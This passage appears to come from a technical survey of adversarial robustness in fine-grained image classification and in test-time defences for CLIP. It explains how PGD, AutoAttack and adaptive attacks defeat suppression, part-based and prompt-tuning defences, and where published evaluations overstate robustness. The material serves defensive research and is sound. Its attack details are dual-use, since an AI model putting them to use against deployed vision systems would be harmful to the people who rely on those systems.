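3. It selects the most confident locations as foreground: 256 at the first depth, then 128, 64 and 32. All other locations count as background.
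4. A graph network merges the features of the selected locations into one prediction, which training improves with the ordinary cross-entropy.
5. At background locations, training pushes the scores of all classes down.

The loss for the last step is $\sum_k (\tanh(Y_k)+1)^2$, where $Y_k$ is the background score of class $k$. A score of 0 adds 1 to the loss, and a score of −2 adds about 0.001. With a Swin transformer and images of 384 by 384 pixels, the module selects 32 of the 144 locations in the deepest grid, which is 12 by 12.

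On CUB, background suppression alone raised clean accuracy from 92.0% to 92.4% with the large Swin network and from 88.2% to 88.4% with ResNet-50. The complete HERBS method also mixes features from different depths and trains one set of classifiers to imitate the softened predictions of another, and it reached 93.1% with Swin.

### Salient-region suppression

Song and Yang (2021), in *Feature Boosting, Suppression, and Diversification for Fine-Grained Visual Classification*, start from the observation that attention-based networks tend to concentrate on the most salient part and neglect others that also separate the classes. Their module divides the feature map into vertical strips. A small convolution rates the importance of each strip, and a softmax scales the ratings $b_i$ so that they add up to 1. The module then produces two versions of the feature map:

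- The boosted version multiplies each strip by $1 + 0.5\,b_i$. It goes to a classifier for the current stage of the network.
- The suppressed version halves the strip with the highest rating and leaves the others unchanged. It goes to the next stage.

If three strips have ratings of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the boosted version multiplies the strips by 1.25, 1.15 and 1.10, and the suppressed version multiplies them by 0.5, 1 and 1. The next stage receives a weakened signal from the highest-rated strip, which encourages it to use the others. Song and Yang insert the module after each of the last three stages of a network. Another module supplements each stage's features with the least similar information from the other stages. The final prediction is the average of the three classifiers' predictions.

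With ResNet-50, this network correctly classified 89.3% of birds, 92.7% of aircraft, 94.4% of cars and 88.2% of dogs on the four standard datasets. *Self-Supervised Learning for Fine-Grained Visual Categorization* (2021) similarly hides the peaks of the class activation maps, which show how much each location contributes to a class's score.

### How suppression could help or hurt under attack

The linear classifier from the discussion of similar classes shows when suppression can help. There, the smallest budget that flips a label is the gap between two class scores divided by the sum of the absolute weight differences. Both quantities are sums over pixels, so they can be split by region. If region $r$ contributes $m_r$ to the gap and $s_r$ to the weight sum, the attacker needs a budget of

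$$\varepsilon^* = \frac{\sum_r m_r}{\sum_r s_r}.$$

Suppose that an image has three regions with these values:

| Region | Contribution to the gap | Contribution to the weight sum | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beak | 0.6 | 30 | 0.020 |
| Wing | 0.3 | 30 | 0.010 |
| Background | 0.1 | 40 | 0.0025 |
| Whole image | 1.0 | 100 | 0.010 |

With all three regions, the attacker needs a budget of 0.010, or about 2.5/255. Without the background, the budget rises to 0.9/60 = 0.015, even though the gap is smaller. Removing a region helps whenever its ratio of gap to sensitivity is below that of the whole image. A background that provides little evidence but strongly affects the scores is ideal to remove.

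The same arithmetic weakens the case for salient-region suppression. Using more cues does not necessarily make a network harder to fool, because a limit on the change to each pixel still lets the attacker alter every cue at once. A classifier that uses only the beak can withstand any budget below 0.020, and adding the wing lowers this to 0.015. Another cue helps only if its ratio is higher than that of the cues already in use. A gain in clean accuracy shows that the cue widens the gap on some images, but it does not measure the ratio.

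This calculation assumes a fixed choice of suppressed regions, but a real attacker can change that choice. HERBS shares a weakness with Nakka and Salzmann's attention map, in that raising the score of a single species at a patch of water can be enough to get the patch selected. Training lowers background scores on clean images but does not limit how far a perturbation can raise them. The background can also affect the decision without being selected, because HERBS adds up the outputs of nine classifiers and only one of them merges the selected locations.

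In Song and Yang's module, a tiny perturbation can change which strip the network halves. If two strips have ratings of 0.34 and 0.33, for example, the perturbation can reverse their order. The network may never have learned to classify that image with the newly chosen strip weakened.

Both methods also make robustness harder to measure. Selecting the 32 best locations or the single best strip is a discrete choice, so the gradient does not show how a pixel change would alter the selection. Plain PGD could therefore overestimate robustness. An adaptive attack would have to apply the smooth approximation of Athalye and colleagues to this choice, or attack the confidence scores and importance ratings directly.

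### Shuffling, cropping and masking during training

Other methods alter the training images and leave the network unchanged at test time. Chen, Bai and colleagues, in *Destruction and Construction Learning for Fine-grained Image Recognition*, cut each image into a 7 by 7 grid of squares and shuffle them within a neighbourhood. The network learns to classify both the original and the shuffled image. Shuffling destroys the overall shape, so the network has to rely on local details.

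Two helper networks operate only during training. One predicts where each square came from. The other classifies images as shuffled or original, and its loss discourages features that respond to the artificial edges between squares. Chen, Bai and colleagues call this loss *adversarial*, but it is unrelated to adversarial examples.

With ResNet-50, the method raised clean accuracy on CUB from 85.5% to 87.8%. Training on shuffled images alone lowered it to 84.1%, because the network never learned the overall layout.

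In *A Large-Scale Study on the Accuracy vs Cost Trade-offs*, Rios, Surya and colleagues (2026) ran more than 2,000 experiments on 17 fine-grained datasets. They examined counterfactual attention learning (CAL), which uses the network's attention maps to crop or mask the training images. At test time, CAL also crops the region with the most attention and classifies it in a second pass. Their extension, CALMix, swaps the informative regions of two training images of the same class. They measured accuracy and compute use but did not test the models against adversarial attacks.

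Their results do show that the second pass is optional. Without it, accuracy fell by at most 9% in relative terms, and the network processed up to 825% more images per second. The second pass could make the network more vulnerable to attack, because a perturbation that shifts the attention map also shifts the crop. The variant without crops avoids this, and an ordinary white-box attack on it would be easier to interpret.

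### Two ways to classify by parts

Part-based models build background suppression into classification. A segmentation network labels each image location as background or as a particular part, such as a bird's head. A second stage chooses the class from this map of parts.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Recognizing Object by Components with Human Prior Knowledge Enhances Adversarial Robustness*, call their model ROCK. Every class has its own parts, so "bird head" and "dog head" are separate labels. ROCK scores each class in turn:

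1. It labels each location of a 28 by 28 grid with the class's most likely part, or as background if the background response is at least as high as those of all the class's parts combined.
2. For each part, it keeps only the largest connected area.
3. It checks which parts touch and compares them with a list of links that people wrote down for the class. For a bird, the torso should touch the head and the legs.
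4. It adds up the segmenter's confidence over the parts in each matching link. Links that are common in the training images receive more weight.

Suppose a bird has only two links, head to torso with a weight of 0.75 and torso to wing with a weight of 0.25, and their confidences are 120 and 80. The bird's score is 0.75 × 120 + 0.25 × 80 = 110. If an attacker turns the few grid cells at the neck into background, the head no longer touches the torso. The first link then adds nothing to the score, which drops to 20, although the segmenter still recognises almost all of the head.

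*Part-Based Models Improve Adversarial Robustness* (Sitawarin, Pongmala and colleagues, 2022) replaces the hand-written rules with a tiny neural network that receives the part map but not the image. One version averages each part's map down to a 4 by 4 grid. Another describes each part with five numbers: a confidence, two coordinates for its centre, and its spread in each direction. Every step is differentiable, so attackers can use ordinary gradients. The loss combines a cross-entropy for the class with one for the part label of every pixel.

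Sitawarin and colleagues hoped that the part labels would direct the network towards overall shape and away from local texture, which they consider less robust. Patch shuffling has the opposite effect, since it removes the overall shape and rewards attention to local detail. If local texture is less robust, the shuffling method of Chen, Bai and colleagues may make a network easier to attack.

### Part-based models without adversarial training

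Li, Wang and colleagues tested ROCK on three datasets, training every network from scratch. Face-Body has two classes, Pascal-Part-C has 8,609 images in 10 classes, and PartImageNet-C has 20,509 images in 125 classes, most of them animals. The researchers could not run PGD directly because checking the links is not differentiable, so they designed five adaptive attacks. Four attack the segmenter, for example by making it label everything as background. The fifth raises or lowers the final score directly while ignoring the check. They gave AutoAttack the gradient from whichever of the five attacks worked best.

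| Dataset | Budget | ResNet-50 | ROCK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face-Body | clean images | 99.9% | 100% |
| Face-Body | 1/255 | 72.3% | 87.4% |
| Face-Body | 2/255 | 12.0% | 43.3% |
| Pascal-Part-C | clean images | 80.0% | 80.7% |
| Pascal-Part-C | 1/255 | 2.9% | 23.3% |
| Pascal-Part-C | 2/255 | 0.0% | 5.7% |
| PartImageNet-C | clean images | 62.1% | 66.7% |
| PartImageNet-C | 0.5/255 | 19.3% | 28.7% |
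| PartImageNet-C | 1/255 | 3.5% | 9.2% |

ROCK was more robust than ResNet-50 in every test, but the perturbation budgets were very small. A change of 0.5/255 is half the smallest step an 8-bit image can store. Even on the ten-class dataset, ROCK had lost most of its accuracy at 1/255.

ROCK's much better results at 8/255 come from weak attacks. AutoAttack had already reduced its accuracy to 5.7% at 2/255, and every perturbation within that budget is also within 8/255, so ROCK's true robust accuracy at 8/255 can be no higher than 5.7%. SPSA, which estimates gradients from the model's outputs, left ROCK with 52.3% accuracy on Pascal-Part-C at 8/255, compared with 10.7% for ResNet-50. SPSA probably missed so many adversarial examples because it used only 5,120 queries for an image with 150,528 values.

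Even the white-box figures may be too high. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) object in *PartImageNet++ Dataset* that ROCK contains a non-differentiable process, which could lead to an overestimate of its robustness. Their objection is especially credible because two of them, Xiao Li and Xiaolin Hu, also developed ROCK. This could happen in the neck example, where breaking a link may take only a few grid cells but the gradient contains no information about which ones.

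An experiment in the original ROCK paper roughly indicates how much ROCK's robustness depends on the link check. Li, Wang and colleagues tested a version that only adds up the segmenter's confidence, a differentiable operation. The table shows accuracy on Pascal-Part-C under 40-step PGD.

| Model | Clean | 1/255 | 2/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 80.0% | 3.5% | 0.0% |
| Segments whole objects, no parts | 82.2% | 14.4% | 2.8% |
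| Segments parts, no link check | 84.8% | 19.4% | 1.7% |
| Full ROCK | 80.7% | 28.2% | 8.6% |

At 1/255, most of the improvement over ResNet-50 remains without the link check, so the objection does not account for it. A model that segments whole objects without dividing them into parts achieves a large share of that improvement. At 2/255, however, almost all of ROCK's advantage comes from the link check, which gradient attacks cannot follow. The check matters less on PartImageNet-C, where accuracy at 1/255 was 10.7% for the full model, 8.8% without the check and 3.9% for ResNet-50.

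Sitawarin and colleagues tested their differentiable models with AutoAttack at 8/255. They trained on Part-ImageNet, which has 24,095 images, and grouped its 158 original classes into 11 broad ones, such as quadrupeds and reptiles. Without adversarial training, ResNet-50 correctly classified 92.9% of clean images, and the two part-based models classified 95.2% and 95.4%. All three had 0.0% robust accuracy.

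They also report that PGD attacks on the segmenter alone reduced the share of correctly labelled pixels to below 10%, yet the two models still classified 34.9% and 30.5% of images correctly. An attack on the class label reduced both models' accuracy to zero. Attacking the part map can therefore miss adversarial examples that an attack on the final decision finds, and four of the five attacks that Li, Wang and colleagues ran on ROCK targeted the part map.

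### Part-based models with adversarial training

Part labels are more useful when combined with adversarial training. The third model in this comparison comes from Li, Liu and colleagues, who wanted to test part-based recognition on all of ImageNet. Their dataset, PartImageNet++, adds part outlines to 100 training images from each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Fifty annotators spent about 8,000 hours drawing 406,364 outlines. A segmentation network trained on these outlines then labelled the parts in the remaining ImageNet training images.

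Their classifier, MPM, is a ResNet-50 with small extra layers that predict the part map from the network's features at three resolutions. MPM uses these layers only during training, so at test time it is an ordinary, fully differentiable ResNet-50, and the objection to ROCK does not apply.

The table compares each part-based model with a ResNet-50 that had the same kind of adversarial training. Robust accuracy refers to AutoAttack at 8/255.

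| Dataset | Classes | Part-based model | Clean: ResNet-50 | Clean: part-based | Robust: ResNet-50 | Robust: part-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes | 2 | Sitawarin and colleagues, 4 by 4 grid | 79.5% | 94.8% | 68.4% | 70.2% |
| PASCAL-Part | 5 | Sitawarin and colleagues, 4 by 4 grid | 47.1% | 49.6% | 37.8% | 38.5% |
| Part-ImageNet | 11 | Sitawarin and colleagues, 4 by 4 grid | 74.7% | 85.6% | 37.7% | 39.4% |
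| Pascal-Part-C | 10 | ROCK | 70.9% | 73.4% | 26.3% | 31.7% |
| PartImageNet-C | 125 | ROCK | 52.6% | 54.5% | 11.5% | 17.3% |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | MPM | 67.1% | 67.8% | 12.6% | 13.6% |

The rows are not directly comparable. ROCK's figures come from the most elaborate of four training recipes. With plain adversarial training, its lead over ResNet-50 was only 1.4 points on Pascal-Part-C and 1.3 on PartImageNet-C. Its link check may also inflate its robust accuracy. MPM was trained on attacks at 4/255, half the budget used in this test. At 4/255, its robust accuracy was 39.1%, compared with 38.1% for its baseline.

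In the models of Sitawarin and colleagues, the benefit is mainly higher clean accuracy at similar robustness. TRADES, a form of adversarial training with an adjustable balance between clean accuracy and robustness, can convert this benefit into robustness. When they set the balance so that all models had about 91% clean accuracy on Part-ImageNet, the model with five numbers per part had 24.1% robust accuracy, compared with 7.7% for ResNet-50.

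They also trained their models without part labels to find out whether the gains came from the labels or the architecture. Without the labels, the 4 by 4 model reached 76.9% clean and 39.6% robust accuracy on Part-ImageNet. Adding them raised clean accuracy to 85.6% but left robust accuracy almost unchanged at 39.4%. The small gain in robustness over ResNet-50 therefore came from the architecture, and most of the gain in clean accuracy came from the labels.

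Part labels can also reduce robustness if they cover too few images. When Li, Liu and colleagues trained MPM with only the hand-drawn outlines, its accuracy at 4/255 fell to 33.0%, below the 38.1% of the model without any part labels. They suspect that the network overfitted to the annotated images.

### Similar species have the same parts

None of these experiments used CUB, Stanford Cars or the other standard fine-grained datasets. Most of the classes they did use, such as birds and cars, have different parts from one another. Two species of albatross have the same parts in the same arrangement, so ROCK's list of links would be identical for both. ROCK could distinguish them only if the segmenter had a separate label for each species' beak. Labeling every part this way in CUB would require 3,000 labels (200 species times 15 parts), and the segmenter would still have to tell similar beaks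 apart, which was the original difficulty.

An observation by Sitawarin and colleagues suggests that attackers would exploit this. When an attack fooled their adversarially trained model, the outlines of the parts usually remained correct, and only the class assigned to the parts changed. Correct outlines help distinguish a bird from a car, but not one albatross species from another.

Labelling would be a smaller obstacle. Sitawarin and colleagues also trained models with only the centre point of each part, which gave 82.6% clean and 39.7% robust accuracy on Part-ImageNet, close to the results with full outlines. CUB already marks birds' body parts with points, so the same experiment would be possible there without new annotation.

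### Masks against patch attacks

Suppressing regions can provide a mathematical guarantee against a different kind of attacker, who can change only a small patch of the image but can change it in any way, for example by putting a sticker on the photographed object. If a mask covers the whole patch, the attacker's changes cannot influence the classifier.

Consider a patch of 32 by 32 pixels in an image of 224 by 224. A set of 36 square masks, each 64 pixels wide and placed in six rows and six columns at steps of 33 pixels, is enough to cover every possible position of the patch with at least one mask. The defender does not know which mask that is, but can find a safe answer in three steps:

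1. Classify the image once under each mask. If all 36 labels agree, output that label.
2. Otherwise, take each mask whose label differs from the most common one, keep it in place, and classify the image again with each of the 36 masks added. If all the new labels match the label of the first mask, output it.
3. If no mask passes this test, output the most common label.

The answer is guaranteed correct if the network classifies the clean image correctly under every pair of masks. Let $H$ be a mask that covers the patch. With $H$ in place, the attacked image is identical to the masked clean image, so the label is correct whichever mask the defender adds. If all labels agree in the first step, they agree with the label under $H$ and are correct. A mask with a wrong label cannot pass the second step, because adding $H$ gives the correct label. If the most common label is wrong, $H$ is among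 the masks in the second step, and it passes.

This proof does not extend to the attacks in the rest of this section, which can change every pixel by up to 8/255 and so leave no clean region for a mask to preserve. Fine-grained data also make the proof's condition harder to meet. If two species differ only in the beak, a mask over the beak removes the evidence, and the guarantee no longer holds for that image. Salient-region suppression might help here, since it trains the network to use other cues when the strongest one is weak. Cues in other regions make the attack harder when the attacker can change only one region.

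## Test-time defences for vision-language models

The defences described so far all start from a network trained on labelled photographs of the classes it must recognise. CLIP, a vision-language model that OpenAI released in 2021, can recognise classes without that training. Several groups have therefore developed defences that leave CLIP's weights unchanged and act only when it classifies an image. Most alter the image in many random ways, classify every version and combine the predictions. A-TPT, published in 2026, adapts this approach to fine-grained data.

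### Classifying by class name

CLIP consists of an image encoder and a text encoder, which output vectors of the same length. OpenAI trained them on 400 million captioned images so that the vectors of an image and its caption point in nearly the same direction. To classify a photograph, a user writes a short text, called a prompt, for every class, such as "a photo of a Laysan albatross". CLIP then picks the class whose text vector is closest in direction to the image vector. The probability of class $c$ is

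$$p_c(x) = \frac{\exp(\cos(f, g_c)/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(\cos(f, g_j)/\tau)},$$

where $f$ is the image vector, $g_c$ is the text vector of class $c$, and $\tau$ is a constant, usually 0.01. Because $\tau$ is so small, slight differences in direction decide the label. If the cosine is 0.30 for one albatross and 0.28 for another, and all other classes are far behind, the probabilities are 88% and 12%.

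CLIP needs only the name of a new class to recognise it, so it can label aircraft variants without any training images from FGVC-Aircraft. The ViT-B/16 version, a vision transformer that divides images into squares of 16 by 16 pixels, correctly classifies 88.3% of cat and dog images by breed, 65.5% of car images and 23.9% of aircraft images. Song and Yang's network, trained on photographs of cars and aircraft, was above 92% on both. CLIP probably does badly on aircraft because few captions on the web name the exact variant.

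CLIP's weights are public, so anyone can run a white-box attack on it. A 100-step PGD attack with a budget of 4/255 reduced ViT-B/16's accuracy to 0.0% on all eight datasets that the defences below use.

### Prompt tuning, averaging and counterattacks

Test-time prompt tuning (TPT) was designed for unusual photographs and not for attacks. It has four steps:

1. Make 63 altered copies of the image by random cropping, flipping and changes such as rotation or posterising. With the original, this gives 64 views.
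2. Classify every view and keep the most confident ones, usually 10%. Confident predictions have low entropy, $\mathcal{H}(p) = -\sum_c p_c\log p_c$.
3. Treat the words "a photo of a" as adjustable vectors, and change them by one gradient step to lower the entropy of the average prediction over the views that were kept.
4. Classify the image with the adjusted prompt, then reset the prompt for the next image.

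TPT alone gives almost no protection. *T-VSS* (Jang, Seo and colleagues, 2026) lists its average robust accuracy on the eight datasets as 1.5% with a ResNet-50 version of CLIP at a perturbation budget of 1/255. Averaging the predictions of all 64 views without prompt tuning gives 40.4%. PGD fits its perturbation to the exact position of every pixel, and cropping or rotating the image disrupts that fit.

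MTA also relies on averaging and does not tune the prompt. It uses the mean-shift algorithm to find the point in feature space where the views cluster most densely. With ViT-B/16 at 4/255, it reached 27.4% robust accuracy, compared with 31.8% for plain averaging.

R-TPT combines averaging with a modified form of prompt tuning. Sheng, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *R-TPT*, split the entropy of the average prediction $\bar p$ over the set $\mathcal{B}$ of selected views into two parts:

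$$\mathcal{H}(\bar p) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{B}|}\sum_{i\in\mathcal{B}}\Big(\mathcal{H}(p^i) + \mathrm{KL}(p^i\,\|\,\bar p)\Big).$$

Test-time prompt tuning (TPT) minimises the entropy of the prediction averaged over augmented views of an image. This entropy is the sum of the views' average entropy, which measures how unsure each view is on its own, and a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the views disagree. Suppose the attacked original is certain of "Laysan albatross" and a cropped view is certain of "black-footed albatross". Both have zero entropy, but their average has an entropy of 0.69 nats, all from the disagreement. TPT would pull the two predictions together, possibly on the wrong label. R-TPT drops the divergence term and only makes each view more certain.

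R-TPT then averages the views, weighting each by how similar its feature vector is to those of its nearest neighbours among the other views. An attacked original usually lies far from its altered copies, so its weight is close to zero. With ResNet-50 at 1/255, R-TPT reached 45.2%, about five points more than plain averaging.

Sheng and colleagues report slightly higher averages because the aircraft column in their tables mistakenly repeats each method's clean accuracy as its accuracy under attack. Even undefended CLIP therefore appears to lose no accuracy on aircraft. The averages above are from Jang and colleagues, who corrected the column.

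TTC makes no altered copies and instead attacks the incoming image a second time. Xing, Zhao and Sebe (2025), in *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back*, noticed that small random noise moves the feature vector of an attacked image less than that of a clean one. TTC adds such noise and measures the movement. If the vector moves by less than 20% of its length, TTC treats the image as attacked and runs a few steps of PGD to solve

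$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\leq 4/255}\ \|f(x+\delta)-f(x)\|.$$

Test-time counterattack (TTC) pushes the image away from wherever the attacker put it, but not necessarily back to the correct class. On 16 datasets with ViT-B/32, it kept an average accuracy of 39.17% at an attack budget of 1/255 and 20.63% at 4/255. *ReACT-CLIP* (Malik, Aremu and colleagues, 2026) reports that existing defences degrade sharply as attacks get stronger, because their correction suits only a narrow range of budgets. The 52.3% that *Backdoor as Probe* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports for its defence at 1/255 therefore cannot be compared with results at 4/255.

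### How A-TPT protects small details

Random cropping is risky when classes look alike. A crop of an albatross may contain the wing and the sea but not the beak, and strong colour changes can erase the markings that separate two species. The model may still make a confident prediction from such a view. In *Towards Fine-Grained Robustness*, Hai, Wang and Wei (2026) designed A-TPT to alter the informative regions less than the rest of the image.

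A-TPT finds these regions with an attention map computed from CLIP's existing weights, whereas attentional pooling learns its map during training. ViT-B/16 divides a 224 by 224 image into 196 patches, represents each as a vector called a token, and adds one token that summarises the image. In every block of the network, an attention matrix $A$ sets how much each token takes from every other token. An older method, gradient attention rollout, multiplies each entry of $A$ by the gradient of a class score $S$ with respect to that entry. Hai and colleagues found that attacks scatter isolated peaks across the resulting maps.

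They replace these gradients with one weight per token. If $T_v$ is the vector of token $v$ as it enters a block, its weight is

$$W_v = \frac{\max(0,\ T_v\cdot\nabla_{T_v}S)}{\sum_k \max(0,\ T_k\cdot\nabla_{T_k}S)}.$$

Each attention matrix has 38,809 entries but only 197 tokens, so every weight combines information that the older method spreads over many separate gradients. The matrix for block $b$ becomes

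$$\hat A^{(b)} = I + \mathbb{E}_h\big[A^{(b)}\,\mathrm{diag}(W^{(b)})\big],$$

where $\mathbb{E}_h$ is the average over the block's attention heads and the identity matrix $I$ stands for the information that bypasses the block. A-TPT uses only the last two blocks. It multiplies the last matrix by the average of the last two and reads off the row of the summary token, which gives a value for each patch.

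Hai and colleagues' proof does not establish their claim that the new weights are more stable under attack. They show that a perturbation of size $\varepsilon$ can change an attention gradient by an amount proportional to $\varepsilon$ and a token weight by at most a constant times $\varepsilon$, but they do not show that the second constant is smaller than the first. Their ablation, in which the older maps gave almost no benefit, is better evidence for the claim.

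Choosing the class for the score $S$ is also difficult because the correct label is unknown at test time. If A-TPT uses CLIP's own prediction, that prediction will usually be wrong on attacked images. This may do little harm when the predicted class is a sibling of the correct one, such as another albatross, because the beak is informative for both species, but it matters more when the predicted class is unrelated.

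With the map, A-TPT creates each view in three steps:

1. It makes a mild version $b_i$ of the image, by flipping and central cropping, and a heavily altered version $\tilde x_i$.
2. It marks the 20% of locations with the highest attention, which is 40 of the 196 patches.
3. It blends the two versions with $x_i = (1-\lambda)\odot b_i + \lambda\odot\tilde x_i$, where $\lambda$ has one value in the marked locations and another elsewhere.

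For example, if a pixel value is 100 in the mild version and 200 in the altered one, it becomes 120 with $\lambda = 0.2$ and 180 with $\lambda = 0.8$. Protecting the beak requires the smaller value in the marked regions, but the appendix lists 0.8 for high attention and 0.2 for low attention, which would alter the beak most under the printed formula. Either the two values or the two versions are probably swapped in the paper.

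A-TPT then keeps the most confident 10% of the views and tunes the prompt for one step, using each view's own entropy as R-TPT does. Finally, it weights the views by the smoothness of their attention maps. The total variation of a map adds up the differences between neighbouring locations:

$$\mathrm{TV}(A) = \sum_{u,v}|A_{u+1,v}-A_{u,v}| + \sum_{u,v}|A_{u,v+1}-A_{u,v}|, \qquad w_i = \frac{e^{-\mathrm{TV}(A_i)}}{\sum_j e^{-\mathrm{TV}(A_j)}}.$$

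Two views may each have a 2-by-2 map with two ones and two zeros. If the ones are side by side in the first map and diagonally opposite in the second, the total variations are 2 and 4, and the views receive weights of 0.88 and 0.12. Hai and colleagues found that fragmented maps often belong to views that show mainly background or damaged details. Smoothness is an imperfect sign of quality, since a completely flat map has a total variation of zero and would receive the highest weight although it singles out no region.

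### Results on eight datasets

Hai and colleagues tested A-TPT with ViT-B/16 under 100-step PGD at 4/255, the attack that reduced undefended CLIP to 0.0%.

| Dataset | Classes | Clean: CLIP | Clean: A-TPT | Robust: R-TPT | Robust: A-TPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pets | 37 cat and dog breeds | 88.3% | 89.5% | 60.2% | 70.5% |
| Flowers | 102 kinds of flower | 67.4% | 70.1% | 44.6% | 52.6% |
| Stanford Cars | 196 car models | 65.5% | 67.9% | 34.7% | 39.2% |
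| FGVC-Aircraft | 100 aircraft variants | 23.9% | 22.5% | 13.2% | 15.1% |
| Caltech-101 | 100 kinds of object | 94.0% | 94.6% | 82.0% | 85.6% |
| UCF101 | 101 human actions | 65.2% | 68.9% | 43.2% | 51.7% |
| DTD | 47 textures | 44.4% | 48.0% | 32.8% | 37.8% |
| EuroSAT | 10 types of land in satellite images | 42.2% | 42.2% | 8.5% | 13.1% |
| Average | | 61.4% | 63.0% | 39.9% | 45.7% |

Only the first four datasets are strictly fine-grained, although Hai and colleagues use the term for all eight. A-TPT beat R-TPT by an average of 6.2 points on those four and 5.4 points on the others, so protecting informative regions helps only slightly more where classes look alike. The gain was smallest on aircraft, at 1.9 points, and A-TPT also lowered clean accuracy there. The test sets did not include CUB or Stanford Dogs.

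The ablation, also with ViT-B/16, gives averages over the eight datasets:

| Attention map | Attention-guided views | Smoothness weighting | Robust | Clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | No | 31.8% | 58.4% |
| Older method | Yes | Yes | 32.3% | 59.1% |
| Token weights | No | Yes | 38.1% | 62.4% |
| Token weights | Yes | No | 41.6% | 62.7% |
| Token weights | Yes | Yes | 45.7% | 63.0% |

Averaging views without an attention map gives about 70% of the full method's robust accuracy. The guided views add more than the weighting does, and neither helps much with the older maps. Hai and colleagues describe the first row as prompt tuning followed by averaging, but its figures match those Sheng and colleagues report for averaging without tuning. Some of the improvement credited to attention may therefore come from the tuning.

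A-TPT is slow because it computes an attention map for every view. With 64 views, it took 2.71 seconds per image on Pets. At that speed, the 8,041 test images of Stanford Cars would take about six hours. With 16 views, it took 0.53 seconds per image, and robust accuracy on Pets fell only from 70.5% to 69.8%. Su and Balogh (2025) report in *ATAC* that, on a single graphics card, undefended CLIP took 3.6 seconds to process 1,000 images, TTC took 20.7 seconds and R-TPT took 916 seconds.

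### Attacks that ignore the defence

The robust accuracies in these tables come from attacks on undefended CLIP. Sheng and colleagues compute the adversarial examples on CLIP before adaptation, arguing that real attackers know the public model but not what its users have added. Xing and colleagues likewise assume that the attacker knows CLIP's weights but not the counterattack used to defend it. *Beyond False Stability* (2026) describes this as the standard protocol for test-time defences of vision-language models.

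Hai and colleagues follow the same protocol. Their figures for R-TPT also come from the original evaluation, apart from the corrected aircraft result. According to their appendix, A-TPT resets and tunes the prompts for each image "after attacks", and they report no attack computed through the altered views, the attention map or the prompt tuning. The defended system therefore faces a transfer attack, with undefended CLIP as the substitute model. The 45.7% measures how often A-TPT recovers the label when the attacker does not know about the defence, and it is only an upper limit on accuracy against an attacker who does.

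Using other attack algorithms does not remove this limitation if they also target undefended CLIP. Hai and colleagues tested three more, including FGSM, and A-TPT beat R-TPT under all of them. Jang and colleagues found that R-TPT had 39.2% accuracy on Flowers under AutoAttack, compared with 44.6% under PGD. AutoAttack is normally a stringent test, but here none of its four attacks had access to the defence.

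### Comparison with adversarially trained CLIP models

Adversarial training of CLIP produces robustness that carries over to datasets not used in training. TeCoA fine-tunes the image encoder so that attacked images still match the text of their correct class. FARE does the same without labels. APT keeps the encoders fixed and learns a prompt from attacked images, and it can be combined with TeCoA. Hai and colleagues compared these methods with A-TPT on ViT-B/32 at 4/255, averaging over the eight datasets.

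| Method | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|
| TeCoA | 33.4% | 32.2% |
| APT with TeCoA | 40.2% | 38.9% |
| FARE | 42.2% | 40.3% |
| A-TPT | 58.6% | 40.3% |

A-TPT matches FARE's average robust accuracy and is 16 points more accurate on clean images. FARE's average includes an error in the Aircraft result from Sheng and colleagues' tables, and the correct average is 40.2%. FARE is more robust on four of the eight datasets, including Pets (73.8% against 66.4%) and Cars (34.4% against 31.8%), while A-TPT is more robust on Flowers and Aircraft.

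The trained models lose suspiciously little accuracy. An attack at 4/255 that lowers FARE's accuracy by only two points is unlikely to be a white-box attack on FARE. The same TeCoA model appears twice in the paper by Sheng and colleagues, with identical clean accuracy on every dataset. Its robust accuracy is 32.2% in the comparison of trained defences, but 12.3% in a separate test of R-TPT on top of TeCoA, where TeCoA was also evaluated alone (again with the aircraft column corrected). Sheng and colleagues partly attribute the lower results in that test to robust models producing more difficult adversarial examples, which implies that they attacked TeCoA directly there. The 32.2%, and the similar figures for FARE and APT, must then come from attacks on ordinary CLIP.

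The comparison is therefore fair, but it measures only resistance to transferred attacks. The trained models are much weaker under direct attack. At 4/255, Xing and colleagues measured robust accuracy of 10.03% for TeCoA and 3.67% for FARE, averaged over 16 datasets. They had fine-tuned both models on Tiny ImageNet, a small version of ImageNet, so other versions of the models may do better. Their study also favours TTC, because it used a white-box attack on the trained models but an attack on TTC that did not account for the defence.

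Test-time defences can also be added to an adversarially trained model. Adding R-TPT to TeCoA raised robust accuracy from 12.3% to 21.2% and lowered clean accuracy from 33.4% to 30.9%. The attacks were computed on TeCoA and did not account for R-TPT, so this gain in robust accuracy is an upper limit.

### Attacks on the whole defence

Earlier research suggested that adaptive attacks would break these methods. Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, re-examined a range of test-time optimisation defences for ordinary image classifiers. None was significantly more robust than a fixed model, and some made the underlying model weaker. Xing and colleagues acknowledge that adaptive attacks can get around such defences.

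Two groups have since attacked test-time defences for CLIP with full knowledge of them. Jang and colleagues computed the PGD gradient through the random views and the optimisation that follows. They tested R-TPT; TTP, which learns a border of padding around the image; and their own T-VSS, which corrects the image's feature vector directly. Su and Balogh attacked TTC with a method that TTC's developers had proposed, which limits how far the counterattack moves the feature vector. They also attacked their own ATAC, which corrects the feature vector using the average difference between the image and five altered views.

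| Defence | CLIP version | Data | Attack ignores the defence | Attack includes the defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-TPT | ViT-B/16 | Flowers | 44.6% | 0.0% |
| TTP | ViT-B/16 | Flowers | 47.2% | 0.9% |
| T-VSS | ViT-B/16 | Flowers | 50.6% | 4.0% |
| R-TPT | ResNet-50 | Flowers | 51.9% | 25.8% |
| TTP | ResNet-50 | Flowers | 35.2% | 1.5% |
| T-VSS | ResNet-50 | Flowers | 54.0% | 40.1% |
| TTC | ViT-B/32 | Six datasets | 16.5% | 1.3% |
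| ATAC | ViT-B/32 | Six datasets | 76.7% | 7.2% |

On Flowers with ViT-B/16, R-TPT has no robustness against an attacker who knows the defence. On textures, its robust accuracy is 2.1%. TTC's robust accuracy falls to zero on Pets and Stanford Cars. These results show that neither method is robust to white-box attacks at 4/255, though both may still help against an attacker who has only the public CLIP model.

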